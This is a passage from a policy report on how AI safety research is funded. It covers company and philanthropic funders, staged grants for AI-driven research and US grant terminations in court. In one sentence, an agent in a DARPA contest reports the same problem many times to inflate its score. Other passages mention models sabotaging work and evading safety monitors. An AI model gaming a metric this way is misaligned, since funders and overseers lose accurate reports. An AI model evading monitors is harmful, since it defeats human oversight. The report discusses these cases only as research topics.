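Awarding grants in rounds also fixes the research agenda. AISI wrote its questions before the launch in July 2025, and a two-year project that began in March 2026 will still be working on one of them in 2028. AISI planned to expand the agenda in future versions, but a new version does little for researchers if there is no open call. DARPA's plan to issue updates and calls every six months for AI Forge is better, at least in theory.

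### Money from the companies under study

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the coalition in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough to fund 12 average-sized projects. AI companies therefore help fund research on the safety of their own products, alongside a government body that tests those products.

Their cloud credits let academic teams run some of the large experiments they can rarely afford, and company money can arrive quickly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the grant as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such work "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". If the fund does choose projects that no company plans to do, a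 company's own research is less likely to overtake them.

Companies that contribute to the fund could steer money towards research that suits them. OpenAI has promised that its contribution will not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects, but that process allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore follow the rules and still decline to pay for a project that might embarrass it.

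The size of the coalition limits the damage any one company can do. If one company turned down a good project, another partner could fund it, and OpenAI could have picked 12 projects entirely to its own taste without affecting the other 48. Companies may have more influence over what researchers propose, which a selection panel can't correct because it sees only the proposals submitted. AISI wrote the research agenda, but it also referred applicants to lists of problems from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers who hope for a job or another grant from a company may also avoid subjects that would annoy it.

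A company could do the most harm by restricting publication, because a finding that a model is unsafe helps nobody if the team cannot release it. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the funder, and that projects with venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. It advised them to check with their research sponsor. A standard right to publish, with a short delay for security flaws, would protect the research better than a promise about selection. Outsiders could also check for bias if they knew who funded each project, as they do for CIFAR's four.

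## Philanthropic AI safety funds: quick decisions and few grantmakers

Private foundations can move much faster than a government department. In July 2026 the research organisation Resolution announced a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Only six weeks had passed between the first conversation and confirmation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund are much smaller. All four funders can decide quickly because few people have to agree, but this also makes them depend heavily on those people's time and judgement.

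### Who decides, and how long it takes

| Funder | Sums | Who decides | Time to decision | Length and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | an investigator and usually one other person | about two and a half months promised in a 2025 call; 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases | first grants often 1 to 2 years, recent large renewals 2 to 3 |
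| SFF, main round | $34 million in 2025, $63 million in 2026 | part-time recommenders and the donors | 6 to 8 months planned for a round; 161 days from deadline to results in 2026 | a new application each time |
| LTFF, closed in August 2026 | $1.2 million in 2025 | part-time fund managers | 6 to 8 weeks at its successor, with a warning of delays | often about a year for individuals |
| Manifund's regranting | $2 million in 2025 | one regrantor per grant | days | varies, from weeks to months |

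Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, more than in all of 2025. It had shortened its investigations and removed approval steps. Twelve days after first discussing an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, it approved $10 million for the project. The foundation and its grantees chose which fast decisions to publicise, so the typical wait is probably longer. Its open calls for training programmes and events still allow up to three months.

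SFF advises donors instead of holding a large fund of its own. Each recommender ranks the applications, and the donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. In 2026 twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is also the main donor to Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that SFF recommended 115 grants worth $63 million in that round, although it had expected $14 million to $28 million.

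The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds admitted that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delays, and that some recommended applications never received the company's help. AI's time horizon went through about 1.2 doublings between the application deadline and the results.

The LTFF specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. From 2017, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and accepts applications at any time. The launch announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, gave no target for response times because the team did not want to promise one it might miss. The fund now states six to eight weeks but warns applicants to expect longer.

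Manifund gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they choose. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and a single regrantor can approve a grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant.

### Four ways to save time

One way to decide quickly is to ask for very little at the start. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest, and they could expect an answer within two weeks. Only applicants invited to continue had to submit a full proposal, and the foundation aimed to decide about two months later. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months on projects typically lasting six months to two years.

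In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants spend at most an hour on the expression of interest and two to six hours on the full proposal. Suppose 100 teams apply and the foundation invites 20 to continue. If the first stage takes an hour and the second takes four, the teams spend 180 hours. If all 100 had to write the full proposal, they would spend 400. But the foundation still has to read the short applications, and Coefficient Giving closed this call in January 2026 to free staff to find projects themselves.

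A regrantor with a delegated budget can approve a small grant to a researcher they already know without holding a meeting or persuading anyone else. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Joel Becker, who paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Under the minimum plan for 2026, 10 to 15 regrantors would start with $100,000 each, and those who made promising grants would receive more.

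Delegation works for larger sums too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about 40 "speculators", trusted people who each control $400,000 to $500,000. They make advances, called speculation grants, to teams that cannot wait for the main round. SFF says most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, while a main round takes six to eight months. An advance also guarantees that the main round will consider the application. If the main round's recommenders then reject the application, the funder has lost only the advance.

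SFF reports that over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. An application normally needs one to be evaluated, so this figure is not a success rate. SFF has rewarded speculators with larger budgets when their choices later turned out well. If speculators gain more from a success than they lose from a harmful failure, they may back projects that are bad bets for everyone else.

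Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together, lets selected people make immediate grants. The platform repays them from the first money the project wins in the next round, so a successful project gets its money earlier without getting it twice.

The fourth method is to use renewal instead of milestones. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving typically offered new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and considered renewal after seeing some results. It could also add money early if a project was clearly succeeding. As with a first-phase DARPA award, funding ends unless the funder renews it, and the funder can consider whether the work is still worth doing.

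The drawback is that renewals are becoming less frequent as grants grow. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Even during the two-year grant, AI's time horizon doubles more than five times.

These organisations can avoid some of the danger if they are free to change projects. Coefficient Giving offers unrestricted "general support" to groups with a good record, but in its governance call it expected their future plans to closely resemble their past successes. This is a sensible test in a stable field, but in AI it could discourage a team from dropping the work that won it the grant.

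### Are grantmakers really the shortage?

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. When its AI teams were hiring in May 2026, they estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They argued that with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

The sums are plausible. Manifund counts 43 people on the foundation's AI-focused teams, so $1 billion a year is about $23 million per person, and more per grantmaker because not all of them choose grants. But a high average does not show that an additional grantmaker would find equally good projects.

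A part-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) objected that several well-known safety organisations could already use more money, and that SFF's recommenders distribute millions after a month or two of work. The recommender asked why a foundation with far more staff could not do the same.

Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some organisations want other donors, some have uses for money that don't meet the foundation's standard, and others are waiting for an investigation. Most new staff time would also go into deciding which organisations ought to exist and finding people to start them, which takes much longer per dollar than choosing among applications. A shortage of grantmakers is therefore plausible for this kind of work, but less so for giving more money to established groups, where part-time recommenders seem able to help.

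In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the LTFF's outgoing managers argues that the field most lacks the ability to notice neglected ideas and act on them. The outgoing managers doubted that the main need was more hours of evaluation. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or running organisations, so they rarely develop deep views of their own. The LTFF relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants in the rest of their time. But people with demanding jobs may answer applicants slowly, and the Transformative AI Fund has chosen a full-time team partly to be more reliable.

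Regranting is another way to address the shortage of grantmakers. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This argument is persuasive for small sums but weakens as budgets grow and regrantors run out of projects they know well.

Manifund cites a group of early successes as evidence. Regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund estimates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme had spent in total. But this measures how much another funder later paid, not how much safer AI became, and Coefficient Giving's $160 million is itself a bet on future research. Manifund also picked its best grants after seeing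 what happened, so we can't tell from its list how an average regrant performed.

### Judgement without a scorecard

In June 2025 the head of an advocacy group published a long criticism of how these funders choose grants, after several of them had turned the group down. The critic looked up the careers of AI grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF, and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. The rejection letters contained no scores and little explanation. The critic concluded that the funders relied on intuition, and that this favoured research over political advocacy because most of the staff had been researchers.

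The critic proposed fixing this with a written rubric that assigns points to each criterion. Grantmakers could overrule the total but would have to explain why. The critic had run public funding rounds for homelessness services this way for five years.

One grantmaker replied that advocacy groups would try to collect points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Another had once hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right. An LTFF manager said that no well-functioning fund had formal criteria. The critic countered with examples of foundations that do.

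The other two replies are stronger. Counting the beds in a shelter is easier than measuring a paper's effect on AI risk. ARPA-E's experience also suggests that individual judgement can do as well as reviewers' scores, at least on short-term measures. And the critic had an obvious interest, since the advocacy group had closed for lack of money.

Funders have reason to review old grants even if they don't use a rubric to choose new ones. Coefficient Giving's staff say they have learned from watching hundreds of AI grants since 2015, but outsiders cannot check those lessons, which rest partly on private information. The LTFF's latest narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, but by 1 November it had not published any of its grants.

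The LTFF's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and at one point funded those with an average above 2.9. Applicants who scored 2.8 were probably much like those who scored 3.0, so comparing what the two groups did over the next two years would give a rough estimate of the grants' effect, provided the fund could trace the people it rejected.

### A $100 million grant for automated research

If there are too few grantmakers and researchers, a funder might buy AI labour. One AI safety researcher has proposed grants that grow quickly if a team can show that spending more on AI agents produces more useful safety work.

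| Stage | Total grant | Running AI systems | People and other costs | What the team must show next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million for a year | $3 million | $2 million | results improve as spending rises |
| 2 | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | the improvement continues at higher spending |
| 3 | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | AI companies can use the method |

The funder and the team would agree on a measure in advance. For example, a team that uses agents to search for dangerous behaviour in AI models might plot the number of distinct, serious problems it finds against the money it spends. If the line kept rising, the funder would release the next grant, perhaps only a few months after the previous one.

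Stages make this much cheaper than it sounds. Suppose 30% of teams pass the first stage and half of those pass the second. The expected cost per starting team is

5 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.15 × 108 = $25.4 million.

The funder spends about $169 million for each team that reaches the third stage, including the money for teams that dropped out. If it gave every team the full $127 million at the start, it would spend about $847 million for each successful team.

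The measure is the weak point, because an agent scored on finding problems may report the same one many times, as one system did in DARPA's contest. The proposal therefore asks for human experts to judge whether findings are serious and distinct. But between the second and third stages, spending on AI rises tenfold while the money for people and other costs only doubles. If findings grow in proportion to AI spending and each needs the same expert attention, the share that experts can check will fall to a fifth of what it was. The team would have to automate the checking too, and show that it works, before the third grant made sense.

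Better models could also make the graph misleading. AI's time horizon doubles nearly three times during the first year, so results may improve because the team switched models, not because it spent more. A fair test would try several budgets with the same model and tasks. The team could then repeat the largest run with a newer model to see whether the newer model achieves the same result for less money. If so, the funder might do better to wait a few months before spending the $100 million.

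The approach seems most promising for monitoring, where one set of agents can attempt hidden sabotage while another tries to catch it, and people know the right answer. It is much less promising for new theory because, by the proposal's own account, models are poor at producing good theoretical ideas.

Resolution's grant is the closest real example of the staged proposal. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million and made another $52 million depend on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution plans to use AI in theoretical and experimental alignment research. The announced conditions concern its capacity to spend the money and don't require proof that more spending produces more safety, so the grant risks more on one team than the staged proposal would allow.

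### Short grants and rolling ones

Large organisations can now get multi-year grants, but many individuals in AI safety have lived on grants of about 12 months. They complain that they cannot plan a career or a family around such short grants, and some leave for more secure jobs. If the next decision could take six months, a researcher on a one-year grant must apply halfway through it, with only six months of work to show.

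Funders give two reasons against multi-year grants. If a fund with $300,000 promises it all to one experienced researcher for three years, it has nothing left for a better newcomer in the second year. Smaller funds also often raise money one year at a time, so they cannot commit money for later years.

One suggestion is to fund people month by month, with continuation as the default. The grantee and funder would agree on roughly what the work should produce, and the grantee would send regular updates. This resembles ordinary American employment, where workers have little legal protection against dismissal but do not have to reapply for their jobs every year.

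Monthly updates need not take much staff time. A funder with 200 grantees would receive 2,400 updates a year, and reading them at 20 minutes each would take 800 hours, less than half of one full-time job. The funder would also find out within weeks if AI advances had overtaken a project. But a month's security is not enough for someone with rent to pay, so such a scheme would need a longer notice period. With three months' notice, the funder's commitment would still be far shorter than a one-year grant, and a good researcher might never have to write another full application.

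Quicker decisions on new grants would also help, because a researcher can tolerate a short grant more easily if the next decision takes days instead of months. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition funding to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes many small grants. BlueDot reports an average decision time of 12 days for people changing careers and five days for grants of up to $20,000.

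### Spend now or save for later?

A funder that cannot find enough good projects this year may prefer to save its money. Toby Ord (2014), in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, explains why the best time to do work depends on the kind of work. The details of a distant risk are hard to see, so research on specific dangers can be better targeted if it is done later. Choosing a direction, improving one's skills and building a field bring benefits over many years, so they should come early. Research that must follow a fixed sequence of steps must also start early, because adding people at the end cannot make up for lost time.

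Ord assumed that the work would take decades. If powerful AI could arrive within a few years, there is much less time for the later work, and some of it has to begin now.

*The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend their capital. They can invest it or spend it on research and influence, and their chance of success depends on how much research and influence they have built up when human-level AI arrives. The best spending rate in the model was at least 5% of capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases, while the field's actual rate at the time was at most 3%. The best rate depends mainly on when AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, along with investment returns and how quickly earlier work loses its value.

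A simpler calculation shows how these assumptions interact. Let k be the share of today's work that will still be useful when it is needed. Saving the money for y years is better if

(1 + r)^y × m × s > k,

where r is the yearly investment return, m is how much useful work a dollar buys later compared with now, and s is the chance that later work still arrives in time. With a 5% return, a two-year wait, no change in what a dollar buys and a 70% chance of being in time, the left side is 0.77. The funder should pay now for a research team that will keep 90% of its value, but not for a study of one model that will keep 20%.

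The result is very sensitive to m. If better AI tools double what a dollar buys, the left side rises to 1.54 and saving looks better even for the team. But as in the wait calculation, a team that starts now and upgrades also gets much of that gain. If a large increase in donations halves the value of an extra dollar, the left side falls to 0.39.

Coefficient Giving expects such a flood, though it is unsure of the size and timing. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. This argument is strongest for building new teams, and much weaker for experiments that any existing team could run later with a better model.

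### What a public funder could copy

Public funders could easily adopt the short first application, as the AI Forge programme already has. They can also delegate small decisions, as the National Science Foundation does with its urgent grants. And they could pay a team a capped advance while a panel considers the rest of its proposal, if the published rules allow this from the start.

Public funders could not rely on their own research and contacts to find most projects, as Coefficient Giving does. Officials may encourage people to apply, but a public body normally has to give others a fair chance at the money and be able to explain its choice. American law required a scored process for the homelessness grants that the critic once ran. A public funder could still allow individual judgement by letting a named official overrule the scores and record the reason.

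Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when one person decides. A reader of the LTFF's closing announcement pointed out that in such a small field, many grants will go to grantmakers' friends and former colleagues. Funders delegate to regrantors because of their personal knowledge, so a rule against funding anyone they know would defeat the purpose. A public body could require a second, unconnected person to approve such grants and publish the connection. This would add perhaps a few days.

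Private donors can also change their minds in ways that public bodies cannot. In October 2026 SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. A government agency that did the same would probably face a legal challenge over political bias.

The LTFF's managers closed their fund partly because its parent charity found grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects legally awkward. A government department would have at least as much difficulty with them. It could instead give an outside organisation a fixed budget for small grants, with public reporting and an audit, but it would have to reassess that organisation whenever the people choosing the grants changed. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, decided that it could not rely on its assessment of the LTFF's old team when judging the fund's successor,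 even though the new fund has a similar purpose (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*).

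## US grant terminations in 2025 and 2026: stopping grants for changed priorities

US agencies terminated thousands of research grants in 2025, and lawsuits soon followed. They ended many of the grants because the new Trump administration did not want to fund the subjects. Unlike ARPA-E, which ends projects for missed milestones, the agencies often did not claim that anything was wrong with the work. They also ended grants that had already been signed, whereas ARIA stopped its competition before signing a contract.

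On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end all "equity-related" grants. On 26 February he gave them 30 days to review their existing grants and, where the law allowed, to end or change some to save money or advance his policies. Termination letters often stated only that the work no longer matched the agency's priorities, according to the federal judge Indira Talwani (2026) in *Memorandum & Order*. At ARPA-E, a programme director takes three months to review about 20 projects, so a large agency could hardly have judged the results of all its grants in 30 days.

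### How many grants, and how much money

The NSF began cancelling grants in the spring of 2025, mainly for research on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) reports 1,552 cancelled grants as of 29 August, with about $860 million unspent. The NSF may have reinstated another 417, about a fifth of all the grants affected. These figures come from Grant Witness, a volunteer-run project that combines government data with reports from researchers.

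The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025) cites an estimate of at least $1.8 billion in NIH funding cut in spring 2025, and possibly more than 3,000 grants terminated. By March 2026, Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) put the lost funding at $518 million, excluding reinstated grants.

The Department of Energy cancelled fewer but much larger awards. EFI Foundation's *The Energy Innovation Project* counts 345 in the year to 20 January 2026, worth $32 million on average.

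| Agency | Awards ended | Money | Awards restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 1,552 by August 2025 | about $860 million unspent | possibly 417 by August 2025 |
| NIH | possibly over 3,000 by October 2025 | at least $1.8 billion cut in spring 2025, $518 million still lost in March 2026 | many, but the total is uncertain |
| Department of Energy | 345 by January 2026 | $11.08 billion | not counted |

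The NIH figures suggest that most of the money came back, but they may measure different things. *Patterns of NIH Grant Terminations and Reinstatements During the 2025 Funding Disruption*, a student analysis of Grant Witness data up to February 2026, puts the loss at $1.73 billion, more than three times Grant Witness's own figure a month later. It classifies 20.6% of 5,419 disrupted grants as terminated. News From The States reports that 47 of Maryland's 79 terminated NIH grants had possibly been reinstated by September.

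The NSF totals vary too. Granted's *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026) reports the agency's own total of $1.4 billion, which probably includes money that researchers had already spent. In June 2026, Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) raised its estimate of the unspent money from $693 million to $762 million after valuing each grant as of the date it was first disrupted.

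A reinstated grant may also be worth less than the original. In *Updates, May 12, 2025* (2025), Grant Witness could not confirm that researchers could draw the money, would get the lost months back, or would keep their full budgets. Suspensions are even harder to count because they do not appear in public grant records. Grant Witness (2026) learned of some suspensions at the University of California, Berkeley. It also found 19 new NSF terminations in April and May 2026.

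### One sentence in the federal rules

The agencies relied on a sentence in the government-wide grant rules, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes. Since 2020, these rules have let an agency end a grant "if an award no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". A 2024 revision requires the agency to state all its grounds for termination clearly in the award.

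The dispute is about whether an agency can end a grant because its priorities have changed since the award, or only because the grant no longer serves the priorities it had then. Suppose an agency funds a five-year study of air pollution in poor neighbourhoods. Under either reading, it can end the study because the sensors turn out not to work. It can end the study because a new president thinks the subject unimportant only if later priorities count.

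Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia asked Talwani to rule that only the original priorities count. The government argued that OMB must have meant something broader, because a neighbouring clause expressly mentions the purposes "for which the Federal award was made" and the disputed sentence does not. It also warned that courts would have to work out when each new priority arose.

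Talwani found the states' reading more natural, though not the only possible one, and looked at the rest of the rules. If an agency could end any grant by changing its priorities, it would have little need for the other grounds for termination, such as a breach of the terms. The rules also require agencies to announce their goals and priorities before researchers apply, which would be pointless if agencies could change them afterwards. A court also does not have to work out when an agency adopted a new priority, because it can read the original ones in the call for proposals.

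On 17 July 2026 Talwani ruled for the states. In Feldesman's *Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities* (2026), grant lawyers expected an appeal.

### The case for letting a new government stop old grants

The administration's argument from democracy deserves weight. A five-year grant awarded at the end of one presidency can outlast the next. Voters who elected a government partly to change public spending might reasonably object if it had to keep funding its predecessor's choices. In court, the government described OMB's job as helping each president carry out "his or her vision".

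Talwani answered that a president can still set priorities for new grants. How quickly this changes the budget depends on how long existing grants last. If an agency awards equal numbers of three-year grants each year, a third of its money becomes free after one year and all of it after three. With one-year grants, a new administration controls the whole budget within a year without cancelling anything. Short grants with a real chance of renewal therefore reduce the need for a power to cancel grants early.

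Accountability and saving money were the other reasons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the administration was concerned about ineffective or inefficient spending when Trump signed a further order on grants in August 2025. Cancelling a grant frees the unspent money, and the Department of Energy chose recipients for only $3.58 billion of new awards in the year it cancelled $11.08 billion. But cancelling can also waste the money already spent. If a three-year study costs $1 million a year and produces its result at the end, stopping after two years saves $1 million but may mean that the first $2 million produces no result.

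Researchers objected mainly to the basis for the decisions. David Skorton, the head of the Association of American Medical Colleges, complained in Thompson Grants' *Stakeholders Balk at Termination, Award Section Directives in EO* that the August order would let "subjective political judgments" replace scientific merit. Some terminations are hard to explain even as policy. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled cell research grant that mentioned the cells' "diversity", a word the administration had flagged. Researchers can fairly complain that the reason for this termination is unclear.

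### Winning in court without getting the money

On 16 June 2025, in the first major ruling on the NIH, a federal judge called the termination of hundreds of grants "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore funding for some of them (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). The judge found the government's directives arbitrary and discriminatory.

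The Supreme Court then made such cases harder to win quickly. In August 2025 it held that ordinary federal courts could review the guidance behind the terminations, but researchers had to take claims over the terminated grants to the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money, and a laboratory could win there long after its staff had left.

This is why the states asked Talwani only about future terminations. They had at least 1,180 active grants worth about $5.4 billion. The ruling gives the states no money for grants they had already lost, and it directly protects only those who sued.

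In August 2026 an appeals court barred agencies from freezing grants en masse under two climate and infrastructure laws, but would not force them to pay the grants out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

Researchers at the University of California did better by relying on the constitutional right to free speech. An appeals court found that the NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities had probably violated that right by ending grants because of their links to diversity. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeal, which leaves the ruling in place but does not mean that the Court agrees with it (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026). Reports of the sum involved range from $150 million (Daily Bruin, *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s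 appeal regarding UC grant suspension*, 2026) to roughly a billion dollars (LAist, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026), perhaps because they count different groups of grants.

### A wider power, on hold until 11 December

The August 2025 order would settle the argument about priorities by changing the rules. It directed agencies to ensure that grant agreements allowed termination when an award no longer served their priorities, and gave them until 6 September to review their existing terms. It also directed OMB to require "termination for convenience" in all discretionary grants, for which the agency chooses the recipient. This lets an agency end a grant because it considers that to be in its own interest, even if the team has done everything it promised.

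OMB and 41 other agencies proposed the new rule on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The law firm Akin Gump notes that agencies could also suspend any award for up to 90 days. A 90-day suspension would take up a quarter of a one-year AI safety grant, and AI's time horizon would grow about 1.6-fold in that time.

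The proposal drew almost half a million responses and threats of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Senate Democrats argued that it exceeded OMB's authority and weakened Congress's control of public money. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) objected that political appointees would also review every competitive award before the agency made it.

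Congress responded in January 2026 with a spending law under which the Department of Energy "shall not terminate a federal award" because the award no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities. It then blocked OMB's rule until 11 December in a temporary funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September. The temporary law passed by 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), so many Republicans must have supported it.

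In early December, none of the proposed funding bills included an extension of the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. The block may also not cover everything. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by the biologists' organisation AIBS, reports that the NSF has dropped the draft grant terms that rested only on OMB's proposal, but that other agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies.

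Congress passed the energy law in response to mass cancellations, but the law may unintentionally make it harder for the department to stop a project that new technology has overtaken. Talwani's ruling still lets an agency end a grant that can no longer achieve its original goals. Read literally, the energy law forbids this unless the department has another ground, such as a breach of the terms.

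### Staff, trainees and trust

The databases track money and grants much better than they track effects on people. In the states' lawsuit, a New Jersey official said in a sworn declaration that graduate assistants, project managers and other staff would lose their jobs or paid work if one grant were cancelled. This was a prediction by a party to the case, not a count of people who had left.

The closest measurement is the study of gaps in NIH funding described earlier, in which staff at laboratories with only one main grant became more likely to leave. The 2025 terminations may have done more damage, since many groups lost money at once and were less able to hire one another's staff. But a quick court order may have limited the harm for some groups.

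Trainees were vulnerable to grant terminations because their salaries often depend on one award. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes a postdoctoral researcher with a five-year NIH award that was supposed to pay her salary and later help her start as a professor. Even after a court ruling marked the grant for reinstatement, she had "no idea" whether she would receive the remaining four years of funding.

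Unspent money gives a rough idea of how much work was left unfinished. One cancelled grant, for a study of how a Maryland programme affected underrepresented college students, had $1.7 million left. But unspent money is a poor measure of lost knowledge. A team that has collected all its data may need only a few thousand dollars to publish, so cancelling its grant can lose more knowledge than cancelling one in its first month, when most of the money is unspent but the team has little more than plans.

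The evidence on whether people are still willing to apply for grants is testimony. A researcher whose NIH grant had been restored told the Chronicle that she did not fully trust that another termination wouldn't follow. The states told the court that they were unsure whether they could rely on new grants even if they won them. Neither statement shows how many people have stopped applying. A better test would compare applications before and after 2025 in the fields the government targeted and in similar fields it left alone.

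### Stopping an overtaken project without losing trust

AI safety was not among the NSF's main targets. The closest target was misinformation research, which includes some work on AI-generated text and images. The present administration has also called for research on AI control and robustness, so AI safety grants may be fairly secure for now. But a three-year grant that begins in 2027 will still be running when the next president takes office in January 2029, and the NSF can terminate AI safety grants under the same rules as its other grants.

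A funder that wants to end overtaken projects needs a power that could also end sound ones. The ARPA-E example shows what misuse would cost. There, a reliable review after the first year gave the funder an expected gain of $1 million on a three-year, $3 million project with a 20% chance of a $12 million result. Now let h be the chance that the funder ends a successful project after its second year for reasons unrelated to its results. The expected gain in millions of dollars becomes

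0.2 × (9 × (1 − h) − 2 × h) − 0.8 = 1 − 2.2 × h.

If h is 10%, the gain falls to $0.78 million, and at about 45% it disappears. The estimate leaves out good teams that never apply because they expect to lose their funding, so the true loss is larger.

Stated grounds for termination are the most important protection. When OMB introduced the disputed sentence in 2020, it said an agency might use it, for example, if new evidence showed that an award's objective was ineffective at achieving the programme's goals or raised serious doubts about its feasibility. Some AI projects overtaken by newer models would clearly qualify. If a programme aims to detect sabotage by the strongest available models, and new models easily evade a team's monitor, the project no longer serves the original goal.

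The case is less clear if the monitor works but a company releases an equally good one for free. The team can still do what it promised, so neither of OMB's examples quite fits. A funder could solve this by stating in the call for proposals and the award that funding may end once an equivalent tool is publicly available. The team would know the risk before applying, and a court could check whether such a tool existed. This ground for termination also doesn't depend on anyone's political views.

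Notice and closing payments protect the people on a project that rightly ends, and they cost a funder little unless it cancels many projects in the same year. Suppose a funder supports 50 teams at $1 million a year each. If it stopped three teams in one year and gave each three more months of funding, it would spend $750,000, or 1.5% of its annual budget. If it stopped 25 teams on the same terms, it would spend $6.25 million, or 12.5%.

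An appeal has to be quick to be useful. If it takes six months, AI's time horizon grows about 2.6-fold before anyone knows whether the team can continue. Someone outside the programme could instead decide within a few weeks whether the stated reason for ending the grant applies, which is a much narrower question than whether the research is good. The funder would keep paying salaries in the meantime.

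British terms protect teams less on paper, since the Alignment Project's agreement requires about six weeks' notice of termination but no stated grounds. The European Union comes closer to a rule for projects overtaken by technical progress, because the model agreement for Horizon Europe, its main research programme, allows termination when a project has lost its scientific or technological relevance. The funder must first explain its intention and give the team 30 days to respond, which is less than a quarter of the time it takes AI's time horizon to double.

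## What the cases imply for grant length, reviews and stopping rules

The eight cases cover most of the choices open to an AI safety funder, but few of them provide good evidence about results.

| Case | Time to award | Commitment length | Review interval | Grounds for stopping | Who decides | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 47 days to a decision, planned | 24 months, never signed | quarterly | AI companies likely to deliver anyway | programme director and two senior managers | the agency's own account |
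| ARPA-E | not reported, after up to 18 months of programme design | 6 months to 4 years | quarterly | missed milestones | programme director recommends | internal records of 440 projects, no control group |
| DARPA, AI Exploration | 90 days from the call, planned | up to 18 months in two phases | between phases | weak first phase or lack of money | DARPA | rules only, though the separate prize contest has full results |
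| Howard Hughes (HHMI) | not reported | 5 years, later 7 | once per term | weak record at renewal | HHMI, after expert review | matched comparison, open to selection bias |
| Fast Grants and UKRI | 2 to 14 days to a decision, against a UKRI median of 194.5 | 12 to 18 months for UKRI's pandemic grants | monthly updates at Fast Grants | none reported | 20 scientists, against UKRI's panels | a survey of grantees and a review of UKRI's process |
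| Alignment Project | 162 days to the announcement | 6 to 24 months planned, six weeks in law | monthly | poor progress, or any reason with notice | DSIT | no results yet |
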